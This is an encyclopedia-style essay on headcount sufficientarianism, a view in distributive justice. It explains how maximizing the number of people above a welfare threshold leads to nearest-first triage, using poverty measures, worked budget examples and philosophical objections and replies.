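# Headcount sufficientarianism and triage toward people just below a welfare threshold

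## Counting how many people have enough

Sufficientarianism is a family of views about distributive justice, which concerns who should get what. Sufficientarians think it is especially important that people have enough of some good, such as welfare, income, or health. The level that counts as enough is called the threshold. The modern debate goes back to "Equality as a Moral Ideal", a 1987 essay in which the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that economic equality is not valuable in itself. He held that what matters morally is whether people have enough, not how much they have compared with others.

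The idea is widely held outside philosophy. In *Sufficientarianism*, Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022) cite two-tier health systems, which guarantee basic care to everyone and leave extras to private insurance. They also cite American debates over school funding, which since a 1973 Supreme Court ruling have focused on whether every district offers an "adequate" education.

When there is too little to go round, sufficientarians need a rule for deciding who goes without. The simplest comes from headcount sufficientarianism, the view that a distribution is better the more people in it have enough, whatever else is true of it. This view favours giving scarce help to people it can lift to the threshold, because helping anyone who will stay below it does not make the distribution better.

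### Forty units for ten people

Frankfurt's own example makes counting how many people have enough seem sensible. Ten people each need at least five units of some resource, such as food or medicine, to survive, and there are forty units. Equal shares give everyone four units, and everyone dies. Frankfurt called it "morally grotesque" to insist on equality in such a case. Giving five units each to eight people and nothing to the other two saves eight, the most that forty units can save. Chung (2016) remarks in *Is Harry Frankfurt's “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?* that anyone who proposes to save fewer than eight would have to explain why more people should die than necessary.

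Frankfurt drew a general policy from this, which is to distribute scarce resources so that as many people as possible have enough. He thought the policy especially compelling where "enough" is the amount a person needs to avoid some catastrophic harm, as it is here.

Frankfurt then added a forty-first unit. Eight people already have the five units each person needs to live, and two have none. He argued that morality does not require giving the spare unit to either of the two, even though everyone else has enough, because one unit would not keep either of them alive and being closer to five is worth nothing to someone who dies anyway.

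Simply counting the people who have enough leads to the same verdict for a cruder reason, which is that eight people have enough wherever the forty-first unit goes. Frankfurt's argument depends on the unit being useless to the two who will die, but the count would still be eight if the unit, while too little to save a dying person, spared that person a good deal of pain.

### The headcount score

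Each person counts as one if their level of welfare, *x*, is at least the threshold, *t*, and as zero if it is not. The headcount score is the sum of these values, or the sum divided by the population to give a share. As Alcantud and colleagues define the criterion, with well-being on a scale from 0 to 1, one distribution is at least as good as another exactly when at least as many people in it reach the threshold. Economists have long measured poverty by the opposite figure, the share of a population below the poverty line. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* notes how close Frankfurt's proposal is to this "head-count ratio".

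Each person adds nothing to the score while their welfare is below the threshold and one point once they reach it, however far above it they rise. If the threshold is five units, raising someone from zero to 4.9 leaves the score unchanged, while raising them from 4.9 to 5 adds a full point. The score also stays the same if someone with four units loses all four, or if someone with five hundred drops to five.

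Alcantud and colleagues give an example of a consequence of this shape. Set the threshold at 1/2 and compare two distributions that differ only for two people, with everyone else at the maximum. In the first, the two people have 5/8 and 0; in the second, they have 3/8 and 1/4. The second distribution moves a quarter of a unit from the better-off person to the worse-off one without reversing their order. Such a transfer counts as an improvement under the Pigou–Dalton condition, a standard principle in welfare economics. But the headcount score is lower for the second distribution, because the transfer takes the better-off person below 1/2 and lifts nobody over it.

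They also prove that four properties together single out this criterion:

- Raising people's well-being never makes a distribution worse.
- People whose level is the same in both of the distributions under comparison make no difference to the ranking.
- There is some level such that everyone's being exactly at it beats any distribution in which one person is below it and all the others share some common level, however high.
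- If one distribution is already better than another, lifting a person in the better one to the very top of the scale cannot make it the worse one, whatever happens to that same person in the other.

The property about a common level seems to protect the worst off, but the property about lifting a person to the top can work strongly against them. With the threshold at 0.5, the count prefers a pair of people at 0.6 and 0.1 to a pair at 0.3 and 0.4. Now raise the first person to 1 in the preferred pair and to 0.99 in the other. The headcount score ranks the resulting pairs, 1 and 0.1 versus 0.99 and 0.4, as equal, even though the first person gains only 0.01 from the former and the second person loses 0.3. Alcantud and colleagues do not offer the proof as a defence of the criterion, and say that a reader who finds one of the properties unacceptable should also reject the criterion.

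### Three claims about having enough

The headcount claim is that we should maximize the number of people who have enough. Writers on sufficiency often conflate it with two other claims, though the three can be held separately. The philosopher Paula Casal, whose 2007 critique set much of the vocabulary, named these two the "positive thesis" and the "negative thesis", and *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) quotes both. The positive thesis is that it matters for people to be above some threshold, where they are no longer deprived. The negative thesis is that certain further distributive requirements are irrelevant. Usually, this means that once everyone has enough, it does not matter how much more some have than others.

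The positive thesis does not require counting heads. Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, reports that sufficientarians today generally put providing "enough, or as close to enough as is possible" ahead of all other distributive goals. On this view, bringing people closer to the threshold has value even if they do not reach it. Two of the philosophers Knight cites, Roger Crisp and Robert Huseby, go further and favour those who are furthest below it. Knight distinguishes the contemporary position from Frankfurt's earlier doctrine, and most living sufficientarians are not headcounters in the sense at issue.

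The headcount claim doesn't need the negative thesis either. Someone could rank distributions by the number of people with enough and then use equality to break ties. Shields replaces the negative thesis with the weaker claim that once people have enough, our reasons for benefiting them further change in character but don't necessarily disappear.

The headcount claim has a strong and a weak form. Dale Dorsey defends the strong one, holding that a state of affairs in which more people obtain the basic minimum is better "no matter the arrangements below and above the minimum". Timmer (2021) quotes this line in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* but prefers to treat the number of people with enough as one consideration that others can outweigh. Headcount sufficientarianism is the strong form, and it implies concentrating help on people near the threshold, which neither of Casal's theses implies.

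### The rival principles

Three other principles serve as the usual alternatives.

Prioritarianism gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Derek Parfit's standard formulation of the view has no threshold. One can write it as a sum over people in which each further unit of a person's welfare counts slightly less than the one before, so a large enough benefit to someone better off can outweigh a smaller benefit to someone worse off.

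Maximin ranks distributions by the level of the worst-off person. It is associated with John Rawls, who also described a fuller version that compares the second worst off when the worst off are equally well off, and so on.

Minimizing total shortfall keeps the threshold but replaces each person's score of one or zero with their shortfall, which is how far they are below the threshold, or zero if they are at or above it. The best distribution is the one with the smallest total shortfall.

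Timmer illustrates the differences with distributions among four people and a threshold of 10. The table adds each distribution's score on three of the four principles.

| Distribution | Levels of the four people | Number with enough | Total shortfall | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 50, 500 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 1, 10, 15, 15 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 4, 8, 14, 50 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The headcount score ranks B first, although three of the four people are worse off in B than in A. One of them loses eight of nine units, and the only gainer gains a single unit. Total shortfall and maximin both give the order A, C, B. Prioritarianism gives the same order, however steeply it discounts benefits to the better off. Any weighting that favours the worse off ranks one distribution higher than another if its running totals, added from the worst off upward, are never lower and somewhere higher.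 Those totals are 9, 18, 68 and 568 in A; 4, 12, 26 and 76 in C; and 1, 11, 26 and 41 in B.

The comparison between A and C is perhaps more telling. All four people are better off in A than in C, yet both have a headcount score of two.

The rivals do not always agree. Suppose a person far below the threshold loses a unit of welfare and a person just below it gains one without passing it. Total shortfall is unchanged, but prioritarians consider the result worse. *Poverty, Indices of*, an encyclopedia entry, criticizes the income-gap ratio, a poverty measure based on the average income of the poor, for a similar reason, because its value is the same whether the poor are equally poor or some of them are desperately poor.

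### Triage

The word "triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort or sieve. Turner and Shah (2024), in *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)*, credit the modern system to Larrey, a French military surgeon of the Napoleonic Wars. In an ordinary emergency department, triage means ranking patients by the severity of their illness. In war and disaster, according to *Assessment of Knowledge Retention in Military Personnel After Training Courses*, staff must also identify casualties too badly injured to survive, because treating them would tie up scarce resources that could help others. The same paper describes the aim as "doing the best for everyone" in daily practice and "doing the best for the most" in a disaster.

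Threshold triage extends disaster triage to any threshold by concentrating help on people it can bring over the threshold and withholding it from people it cannot bring that far. Frankfurt's example of the forty units is a case of threshold triage that closely resembles battlefield triage, since the threshold in both is survival. The resemblance is weaker for other thresholds. A surgeon passes over a dying soldier because treatment would not save him, but an administrator who follows a headcount rule passes over everyone who will remain below the threshold, including people whose lives the help would greatly improve.

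Whether it matters that the score is flat below the threshold depends on how people there fare. In Frankfurt's example the flat score is more or less accurate, because a person with no units and a person with four both die. Few thresholds are like that, and Chung points out that Frankfurt's own is not. Elsewhere in the essay, Frankfurt says that people have enough money when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more, and adds that someone with "just barely enough" does not have enough at all. Five units are enough only for survival, which is a much lower standard.

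Chung reworks the example so that everyone still needs five units to live, but the ten people now need 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units to be reasonably content. Forty units are exactly enough to make the first six content, and the other four die. If eight people get five units each instead, two more people live but nobody is content, so the headcount score falls from six to zero. This happens because the threshold is now above the level needed to survive, and everyone below it counts as zero, whether they survive on five units or starve.

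## How a headcount score spends a limited budget

Frankfurt's ten people each needed five units of food, so the headcount was the same whichever eight of them got it. Usually people start at different distances from the threshold, so lifting some people to it takes more resources than lifting others. Maximizing the headcount then also determines which people get help.

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, consider a policymaker who wants to reduce measured poverty as much as possible with a fixed sum. The poverty line serves as the threshold. The policymaker knows everyone's income and can pay any amount to any individual, which economists call perfect targeting. Each unit of money raises the recipient's income by one unit, and nobody may lose money. Bourguignon and Fields note that without this last condition, taking money from the poorest to lift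 more people near the line above it would reduce the number of poor people even further.

### The choice of measure decides who gets the money

The best way to spend the budget depends on how the policymaker measures poverty. *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 1984) introduced a family of measures that differ only in one number, *a*. Thorbecke had been working on food poverty in Kenya, where survey data showed how far each household fell short of an adequate diet. A plain headcount leaves out that information.

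Write *z* for the threshold, *y* for a person's level, and *n* for the size of the whole population. The measure is

*P* = (1/*n*) × the sum of ((*z* − *y*)/*z*)ᵃ over everyone below *z*.

People at or above the threshold contribute zero to *P*. Everyone else contributes their shortfall, expressed as a fraction of the threshold and raised to the power *a*. When *a* is 0, each person below the threshold contributes one, however poor they are, so *P* is the share of people below the threshold. Minimizing *P* is then the same as maximizing the headcount score. When *a* is 1, *P* is the average shortfall, and when *a* is 2, the average squared shortfall. *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (2010) calls *a* a "poverty aversion" parameter, because doubling a person's shortfall multiplies their contribution by 2ᵃ. As *a* grows without limit, only the condition of the poorest person matters,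 as under maximin.

Bourguignon and Fields prove three propositions about how to spend the budget:

- If *a* is below 1, which includes the headcount, the money should go to the richest of the poor first. This is nearest-first allocation.
- If *a* is above 1, the money should go to the poorest first, bringing them up together to a common level. This is poorest-first allocation.
- If *a* is exactly 1, every allocation that wastes nothing reduces poverty by the same amount. An allocation wastes nothing if all the money goes to people below the threshold and nobody gets more than they need to reach it.

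Suppose the threshold is 10 and five people are at 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9. Their shortfalls are 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1, and the budget is 7.

| Use of the budget | Resulting levels | Number with enough | Total shortfall | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 1, 3, 6, 8, 9 | 0 | 23 | 151 |
| Nearest first | 1, 3, 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 16 | 130 |
| Poorest first | 5.5, 5.5, 6, 8, 9 | 0 | 16 | 61.5 |

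Nearest-first allocation gives 1, 2 and 4 units to the three people closest to the threshold, which uses up the budget. Poorest-first allocation gives 2 units to the person at 1, which brings them level with the person at 3. It then splits the other 5 units between the two, and nobody reaches the threshold.

Any plan that wastes nothing leaves 16 units of shortfall, because the budget removes 7 of the original 23. Such plans differ only in who is left with those 16 units. Nearest-first allocation leaves two people short, one by 9 units and the other by 7. Poorest-first allocation spreads the shortfall over five people as evenly as the starting levels allow. A measure with *a* below 1 is lowest when the remaining shortfall is concentrated on as few people as possible, and a measure with *a* above 1 is lowest when it is spread out.

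We can see why by giving one unit of money to either the person at 9 or the person at 1, ignoring the constants in the formula. With *a* at 2, the unit reduces the sum by 1 if it goes to the person at 9, and by 17 if it goes to the person at 1, whose squared shortfall falls from 81 to 64. With *a* at 1/2, it reduces the sum by 1 for the person at 9 and by only about 0.17 for the person at 1. The headcount is the extreme case, since the unit reduces the number of poor people by one if it goes to the person at 9 and by zero if it goes to the person at 1.

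Nearest-first allocation also leaves a gap in the distribution. People below some critical level stay where they were, and everyone between that level and the threshold is raised exactly to the threshold. Bourguignon and Fields point out that this pattern is the same for any initial incomes and any budget, which affect only where the critical level falls. In the example, a policymaker who works strictly from the nearest downwards lifts the person at 1 only when the budget reaches 23, which is enough for everyone.

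### Why the nearest come first under a headcount

An exchange argument shows that a limited budget brings the most people up to the threshold when it goes to those nearest it. Suppose a plan lifts one person to the threshold while leaving someone with a smaller shortfall below it. If the plan instead gives the first person nothing and the second just enough to cross, it lifts the same number of people for less money. Such swaps can be repeated until the plan lifts the people nearest the threshold. The count never falls, and the money saved may pay for further crossings.

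For example, a policymaker could spend all 7 units lifting the person at 3 over the threshold. Lifting the person at 9 instead would leave 6 units, exactly enough to lift the people at 8 and 6 as well.

The largest number of people a budget can lift is therefore the number of shortfalls it can cover in full, starting from the smallest. In the example, the running totals of the shortfalls are 1, 3, 7, 14 and 23.

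The proof shows that nearest-first allocation never scores worse on headcount than any other plan, but other plans may score equally well. With 7 units there is only one way to lift three people. With 13 units there are five ways, one of which includes the worst-off person by lifting the people at 1, 8 and 9 for 12 units. All five have the same headcount score, so when the budget has some slack, a headcount rule permits helping the worst off but gives no reason to prefer it.

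### Money the score gives no reason to spend

Suppose the policymaker with 13 units spends 7 to lift the three people nearest the threshold. The next person needs 7, so spending the remaining 6 on the two people still below the threshold cannot raise the count.

*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank textbook, works through a similar case in dollars. The poverty line is $1,100, four poor people have $80, $100, $800 and $1,000, and the budget is $1,000. Lifting the two richest of them to the line costs $400, and the remaining $600 is too little to lift either of the others. The textbook concludes that a policymaker judged by the headcount has no incentive to spend that $600, and calls this an inefficiency. Under poorest-first allocation, the two poorest people would share the whole budget and end up with $590 each.

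Subramanian (2004), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy with an Egalitarian Constraint*, assumes that money which cannot reduce measured poverty goes to something else, such as infrastructure. On that assumption, the policymaker with 13 units has a reason to pick the cheapest three crossings and spend the other 6 units elsewhere. If the leftover money has no other use, a policymaker who breaks ties in favour of the worst off can spend it on the two people still below the threshold, bringing both to 5 without changing the score. But a tie-breaking rule makes no difference when the budget is 7, because the only plan that lifts three people uses every unit.

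Subramanian also separates the headcount from the other measures with *a* below 1, whereas Bourguignon and Fields treat them all together. Those other measures fall when a person moves even partway to the threshold, so minimizing them always uses the whole budget. With *a* at 1/2 and a budget of 13, the 6 leftover units would go to the person at 3, who would end up at 9, while the person at 1 would still get nothing.

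### Sen's two axioms

In *Poverty*, the economist Amartya Sen (1976) set out two conditions for a poverty measure. The monotonicity axiom requires measured poverty to rise when a person below the poverty line loses income and nothing else changes. The transfer axiom requires it to rise when a person below the line transfers income to someone richer and nothing else changes. These are modest demands, but Sen observed that the headcount ratio, the most common measure, met neither. For example, a debate about whether rural poverty in India had increased relied on it almost exclusively.

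The five-person example shows both failures. If the person at 3 drops to zero, there are still five people below the threshold, so the headcount violates monotonicity. If instead the person at 1 gives their only unit to the person at 9, the levels become 0, 3, 6, 8 and 10, and the number of people below the threshold falls from five to four. The headcount improves, although the transfer axiom requires the measure to get worse. The sum of squared shortfalls does get worse, rising from 151 to 169.

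A headcount score can also favor ordinary policies that take money from the poorest people. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes a government considering a price increase for a good that slightly poor people produce and very poor people buy. The increase would move money from the very poor to the slightly poor and lift some of the slightly poor over the poverty line, so the headcount ratio would most likely fall. A government that went by the headcount would therefore lean towards raising the price.

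The two failures affect a budget differently. Money is left over because the score fails monotonicity, giving no credit for raising someone who stays below the threshold. That failure does not explain why the nearest people come first. A measure with *a* at 1/2 satisfies monotonicity, but minimizing it still sends money to the people closest to the threshold, because each unit reduces the measure more the closer its recipient is to the threshold. To protect the worst off, a measure must therefore give credit for partial progress, and that credit must not grow as people approach the threshold.

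At *a* = 1, the credit is the same at every distance below the line. This measure satisfies monotonicity but still fails the transfer axiom, because total shortfall does not change when a very poor person gives money to someone less poor who stays poor. All measures with *a* above 1 satisfy both axioms.

Castleman, Foster and Smith (2015), in *Person Equivalent Headcount Measures of Poverty*, quote a later remark of Sen's that a government focused solely on headcounts "faces a strong temptation to concentrate on the richest among the poor". They think the same is true of charities and aid agencies judged by headcounts, and say that policymakers understand the problem well. This claim is about incentives, and the propositions show only what would maximize the score. Whether officials act accordingly is an empirical question.

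A policymaker could also keep the headcount score but restrict how the money is distributed. Subramanian considers a rule that a poor person must never get less than someone less poor. He also assumes that no money goes to people it cannot lift to the threshold, so the rule reverses the order, and the policymaker must first lift the poorest person there. With a budget of 13 units in the five-person example, this lifts one person and uses 9 units.

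But the reversal depends on the second assumption. Without it, the policymaker can get a better headcount score by giving 2 units each to the people at 1, 3, 6 and 8, and 1 unit to the person at 9. This also uses 9 units and respects the rule, but it brings two people up to the threshold, the two who were nearest to begin with. The other three get 2 units each only because the rule requires it.

### Targeting with imperfect information

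Perfect targeting is probably the least realistic part of the problem. The household surveys behind poverty estimates typically cover at most 0.01 percent of a country's population (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*). Many programmes therefore decide who is eligible by proxies for living standards, such as what a house is made of. A policymaker using these proxies cannot pick out the person who is one unit short, and can only choose how much to give to everyone with the same recorded characteristics.

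Sahoo and colleagues prove that this need not remove the bias towards people nearest the poverty line. They call a policy weakly equitable if, as the budget grows, a group that is clearly worse off after the payments so far gets at least as much of the new money as a better-off group. There are always some populations in which the best policy for reducing the headcount fails this test. Minimizing the average shortfall always passes it, and minimizing the headcount leads to the same payments if the groups differ only in their average living standard and people become steadily more common towards the poverty line within each group.

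Under perfect targeting, a unit of money reduces the average shortfall by the same amount whether it goes to the poorest person or to the poor person nearest the threshold. But when the policymaker cannot tell individuals in a group apart, some of the money paid to the group goes to members who already have enough, and only the rest reduces the shortfall. An extra unit therefore reduces the average shortfall most in the group where the largest share of people are still poor. Sahoo and colleagues show that the resulting policy also minimizes the highest poverty rate in any group.

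They then tested both approaches on survey data from 23 countries that together contain half of the world's extremely poor people. Reducing the poverty rate in these countries from 12 percent to 1 percent would cost an estimated $170 billion a year if the policy aimed to minimize the average shortfall. Policies that aimed directly at the poverty rate were no cheaper for the same reduction, and sometimes cost more. With perfect information they could never cost more, since the exchange argument shows that no allocation reduces the headcount more than nearest-first. Sahoo and colleagues explain that to minimize the headcount, a policymaker has to estimate how many people in each group every possible payment would lift to the line, which is harder than making the estimates needed to minimize the average shortfall.

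### Nearest and cheapest

In all of these cases the good is money, and the cost of lifting someone to the threshold equals their shortfall. That equality does not hold for health, education or welfare in general. A routine operation may restore the sight of someone who is almost blind, while years of treatment may do little for someone with a mild chronic illness.

The exchange argument compares only what it costs to lift each person over the threshold, so it supports starting with the people who cost least to lift, whatever their shortfall. Nearest-first allocation is the special case in which the people nearest the threshold are also the cheapest to lift.

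Suppose the five people are still at 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9, but the costs of lifting the first and the last are swapped, so that it costs 1 unit to lift the person at 1 and 9 units to lift the person at 9. The costs for the other three are still 7, 4 and 2. With a budget of 7, a policymaker following a headcount rule would now lift the people at 1, 8 and 6, starting with the worst off, and pass over the person at 9, who is nearest the threshold. With a budget of 9, a policymaker who insisted on helping the nearest first would spend everything on the person at 9. Going by cost would lift three people and leave 2 units over.

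A headcount rule neglects the worst off only to the extent that it costs more to lift them above the threshold. With cash transfers it always does, but in other fields this may vary from one service to the next. Haushofer (2022) observes that research on targeting has concentrated on identifying deprived households, although the best use of scarce resources generally depends on both how poor people are and how much they would benefit from help. A headcount rule counts a benefit only if it moves someone across the threshold.

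Unequal costs also affect who should be helped first to minimize the average shortfall. With equal costs, the average falls by the same amount whoever gets the money. Here, the remedy for the person at 1 removes 9 units of shortfall for 1 unit of budget, while the remedy for the person at 9 removes 1 unit of shortfall for 9 units of budget. Minimizing the average shortfall and maximizing the headcount both put the person at 1 first here.

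The two measures disagree again if the cheap remedy stops short of the threshold. Suppose it still costs 1 unit but raises the person only from 1 to 9.5, and nothing affordable would raise them further. Total shortfall falls by 8.5, more than any other use of one unit could achieve. The headcount score does not change, so a policymaker who follows it would rather put the unit toward lifting the person at 8 over the threshold.

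## The objection from the worst off, and the replies

Most philosophers who write about sufficiency reject headcount sufficientarianism, and for much the same reason. Following it means neglecting the worst off, and sometimes harming them, to give a small benefit to someone much better off. Knight calls this the inverted priority objection, because the charge is that headcounting reverses prioritarianism. Others call it the excessive upward transfers objection.

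### Passing over the worst off, and taking from them

In the milder version of the objection, new help is available but the worst off get none of it. Shields's example, which Timmer discusses at length, sets the threshold at 100 units. A person with 100 is very well off, and a person with 1 is extremely badly off. Someone can give one unit to a person who has 99, or 98 units to a person who has 1. The first option leaves the two people at 100 and 1, and the second leaves them both at 99. Only the first brings anyone up to the threshold, so a headcount sufficientarian must choose it.

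Almost every consideration except the threshold favors 99 and 99. Total welfare is higher, the two people are equally well off, the lowest level is 99 instead of 1, and the total shortfall is 2 instead of 99. Unlike in the cash examples, the person far below the threshold stands to gain 98 times as much as the other person, but still loses out.

The philosopher Richard Arneson gives a version of the case in which millions of people have lives about as bad as those of concentration camp victims. We can either raise them to a moderate quality of life, close to the threshold but still below it, or give one person who is just below the threshold the tiny improvement she needs to reach it. A headcount sufficientarian must help the one person, however many millions there are.

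In the harsher version, there is no new help, and the worst off lose some of what they have. The five people are at 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9, and the threshold is 10. The people at 8 and 9 need 3 units between them to reach it, and the two worst off hold 4. Transferring 3 of those units to the people at 8 and 9 raises the headcount from zero to two and leaves the two worst off with 1 unit between them. Total shortfall stays at 23, but the sum of squared shortfalls rises from 151 to 197.

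Taking 3 units from the person at 6 would lift the same two people and score just as well, so headcount sufficientarianism does not require taking from the worst off in particular. The objection requires only that headcount sufficientarians think taking from the worst off is better than leaving everyone alone and no worse than taking from somebody who has more, and they are committed to both claims.

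A defender could add a rule against taking, like the condition in Bourguignon and Fields's budget problem that nobody may lose money. This blocks the harsher version, but the rule needs a separate justification, such as a theory of rights, because headcount sufficientarianism is a view about which distributions are better and gives no reason for such a rule. The rule also doesn't help in Shields's case, where nobody loses anything. And it can be hard to tell taking from passing over. Suppose a city that has funded a homeless shelter for years moves the money to tenants slightly below the poverty line. Whether it has taken something from the people in the shelter or merely stopped giving depends on what is treated as the starting point.

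In *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, Benbaji discusses another of Arneson's objections, this one about a case where nobody near the threshold competes for help. Suppose that two people cannot be brought up to the threshold, and that one dies painfully at ten while the other dies quickly and painlessly at twenty. If all that matters is how many people have enough, it does not matter which of these deaths a person has. Benbaji calls this version of the theory "obviously unacceptable", and thinks it is an uncharitable reading of Frankfurt. On his own reading, the threshold marks whose claims deserve priority, and a badly off person keeps her claim even if nobody can lift her over it.

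Headcounters can answer this complaint by breaking ties in favour of whoever is worse off. But a tie-breaking rule has no effect in Shields's case, because the numbers there are not equal.

### Dorsey's acceptance of the count

Few philosophers have accepted these consequences openly. Dorsey came closest in 2008, when he defended the strong form of the headcount claim.

Dorsey's 2012 book on the basic minimum helps explain why someone might hold that view. Thomason (2012) reports in *The Basic Minimum*, a review of the book, that Dorsey sees the minimum as a good to promote and denies that a just society must guarantee it to everyone. Dorsey gives the example of a tsunami that destroys six people's homes when society can help only five. He argues that helping the five is just, so a principle that demands the minimum for all six is too strict. If the minimum is a good to promote, it is natural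 to think that the more people have it, the better.

But the tsunami case does not test the objection, because prioritarians would also help the five. All six people have lost their homes, and nothing suggests that the sixth is worse off than the others or could have received a large partial benefit instead.

Dorsey's definition of the minimum makes counting heads somewhat easier to defend. People reach the minimum by achieving a project of their own choosing that gives their life unity and meaning. One could see lives with and without such an achievement as different in kind, which would make it less strange to treat everyone below the minimum alike. Still, people below it differ enormously in how much they suffer. Thomason's review opens with a society that can help only one of two communities, one faring well and the other struck by famine, and she takes it as clear that the society should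 help the second. A headcount sufficientarian would first have to ask how many people the help would bring to the minimum in each.

Dorsey may have moved away from the pure count. In *On objections to welfarism*, a chapter of the same book, Dorsey (2012) uses two principles called "Lexical" and "Prioritarianesque" to compare the value of reaching the minimum with that of falling short. The second name suggests that he had come to give the badly off some extra weight.

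### Increments that are worth nothing

Frankfurt's argument about the forty-first unit of food suggests a different defence, which is that moving closer to having enough does not necessarily make someone better off. Where it brings no benefit, the people passed over lose nothing, so the objection does not apply.

But where smaller rations are worthless, the rival principles mostly agree with the headcount, if we apply them to lives rather than rations. If eight people live instead of none, total welfare is higher, and prioritarians will prefer this result however much weight they give to the badly off. Plain maximin ranks the two outcomes equally, because somebody dies either way, but Rawls's fuller version also favours saving the eight.

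This matters because critics often hold such cases against the rivals. Cato and Chung, in *Why Not Prospect Utilitarianism Instead of Sufficientarianism?*, call them lifeboat cases and argue that prioritarians must divide the food equally and let everyone die. The arithmetic supports them if the prioritarian formula is applied to units of food. If we add up the square roots of people's units, for instance, ten people with four units each score 20, while eight people with five units and two with none score about 17.9. But prioritarians care about how well people's lives go, so food that doesn't benefit the person who receives it shouldn't raise the total.

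Cato and Chung also say that people who die with four units are better off than people who die with none. If so, the units do measure welfare, and perhaps four of them give a few more weeks of life or an easier death. But then units below the threshold have some value, and denying them to the two people who got nothing is no longer obviously right. Frankfurt's example supports the headcount only if the smaller rations are worthless, and in that case the rival views, applied to lives, also imply that the eight should be saved.

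Some benefits, such as a place in a lifeboat or an organ transplant, are close to all-or-nothing. Knight imagines people who need 100 pills to be free of severe pain and can use any extra pills only as decoration. He points out that utilitarians, egalitarians and prioritarians would all care about the hundredth pill, each for their own reasons. Counting the people who have 100 pills is accurate if fifty pills do nothing, but it misses a great deal of relief if fifty take away half the pain.

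Money, schooling and nutrition are mostly like the pills that take away half the pain, because a partial amount still helps. The same is true of capabilities, the things people are able to do and be, which many sufficientarians use in place of welfare. Knight goes through the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, which include life, bodily health and practical reason, and finds that people can apparently have more or less of each. Frankfurt's argument is sound for goods where partial progress is worthless, but such goods are a small part of what governments and charities distribute.

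### A threshold low enough for triage

Another way to defend the headcount is to set the threshold very low. Timmer concedes that the headcount answer in Shields's case seems unjust, but makes an exception for such thresholds. If nobody below the threshold will survive some grave injury, he thinks it may be best to perform as many life-saving operations as possible, which is a headcount rule.

Rescue triage seems right because surgeons save the patients they choose, while those they pass over would have died anyway. The reverse is true in Shields's case, where the person helped gains one unit and the person passed over misses out on 98. Triage is acceptable because of how much each person stands to gain or lose, which a survival threshold usually tracks well.

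Saving the most people from dying of their injuries does not always do the most good. Suppose a surgeon can perform only one of two operations. The first would let a patient survive his injury, though cancer will kill him within a week. The second would give a year free of pain to a patient whose injury will eventually kill her regardless. A surgeon who counted only the people who survive their injuries would choose the first operation, while one who considered what each patient had to gain would choose the second.

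A low threshold limits how much people can lose by being passed over. If welfare cannot fall below zero, someone who would stay below the threshold even with help always loses less than the threshold's value by not getting it. That loss could be almost 100 units in Shields's example, but it would be less than five if the threshold were five. This limit disappears if welfare can be negative. Arneson's people in hellish conditions and Benbaji's child who dies in pain could then be arbitrarily far below even a threshold of bare survival. A field hospital can still give morphine to a soldier it cannot save, which relieves pain without changing the number of survivors.

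Setting the threshold at survival also has a drawback, because a country where everybody survives then gets a perfect score, no matter how its poor live. Frankfurt's own standard of reasonable contentment is far more demanding. Someone who accepts headcounting only for survival needs another principle for nearly every other question of distribution. The headcount would then be a rule for emergencies, which is a respectable position but a much narrower one than Frankfurt and Dorsey put forward.

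### Counting as one reason among several

Timmer, who prefers the weak form of the headcount claim, thinks that both critics and defenders have confused a headcount principle with a separate rule that gives it absolute priority. A sufficientarian can accept the principle without the rule. She can also hold other principles for distributing goods among people on the same side of the threshold, and weigh all these principles against each other.

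In Shields's case, such a person would say that 100 and 1 is better than 99 and 99 in one respect, because somebody has enough, but she can still hold that 99 and 99 is better overall. Timmer gives a second example with a threshold of 10, in which two people can be at 9 and 8, at 10 and 7, or at 10 and 1. The value of one person reaching 10 might outweigh the other's loss of one unit but not a loss of seven. Then 10 and 7 would be better than 9 and 8, and 9 and 8 would be better than 10 and 1.

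Cato and Chung give a formula for a view of this kind. It adds a penalty for each person's shortfall to a fixed penalty for each person below the threshold. The fixed penalty works like a bonus for each person lifted to the threshold. In the simplest version, each unit of shortfall adds one point to the penalty. With a threshold of 10, the total shortfall is 3 whether the two people are at 9 and 8 or at 10 and 7, so any bonus favours 10 and 7. At 10 and 1 the total shortfall is 9, so the bonus would have to exceed 6 points for that outcome to be better than 9 and 8. In Shields's case it would have to exceed 97. With a moderate bonus, the view gives the answer that most people want.

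A moderate bonus is less reassuring when the view is used to divide a budget. Suppose 7 units are available for the five people at 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9. Every plan that wastes nothing carries the same shortfall penalty, so even a tiny bonus favors giving all the units to the people nearest the threshold. The result is the same threshold triage as before, even though the headcount no longer has absolute priority.

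To avoid this, the penalty for a shortfall has to grow more than proportionally with its size. If the penalty is the square of each person's shortfall, the best use of the 7 units depends on the size of the bonus.

| Bonus for each person lifted | Number lifted | Resulting levels |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8.5 | 0 | 5.5, 5.5, 6, 8, 9 |
| 8.5 to 18 | 1 | 5, 5, 6, 8, 10 |
| 18 to 42 | 2 | 4, 4, 6, 10, 10 |
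| Above 42 | 3 | 1, 3, 10, 10, 10 |

Timmer's argument does not determine which row to choose, because he defends a type of view and leaves open both the weight of the headcount and the principle for people below the threshold. Cato and Chung show that a large enough bonus always makes it best to save as many people as possible in lifeboat cases, but they object that the only reason for making it that large is to get this answer. Knight makes a related point about a view that treats bringing people to the threshold, or as close to it as possible, as one value among others. He finds it promising but says its defenders have more to specify than prioritarians do.

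Timmer also argues that sufficientarians must accept the headcount principle in some form. They believe that having enough is valuable in itself, so they must admit that a distribution in which someone has enough is better in at least one way than one in which nobody does. He answers the objection that weighting the principle only limits the damage by saying that a principle can be plausible as one consideration even if it is implausible as a final verdict.

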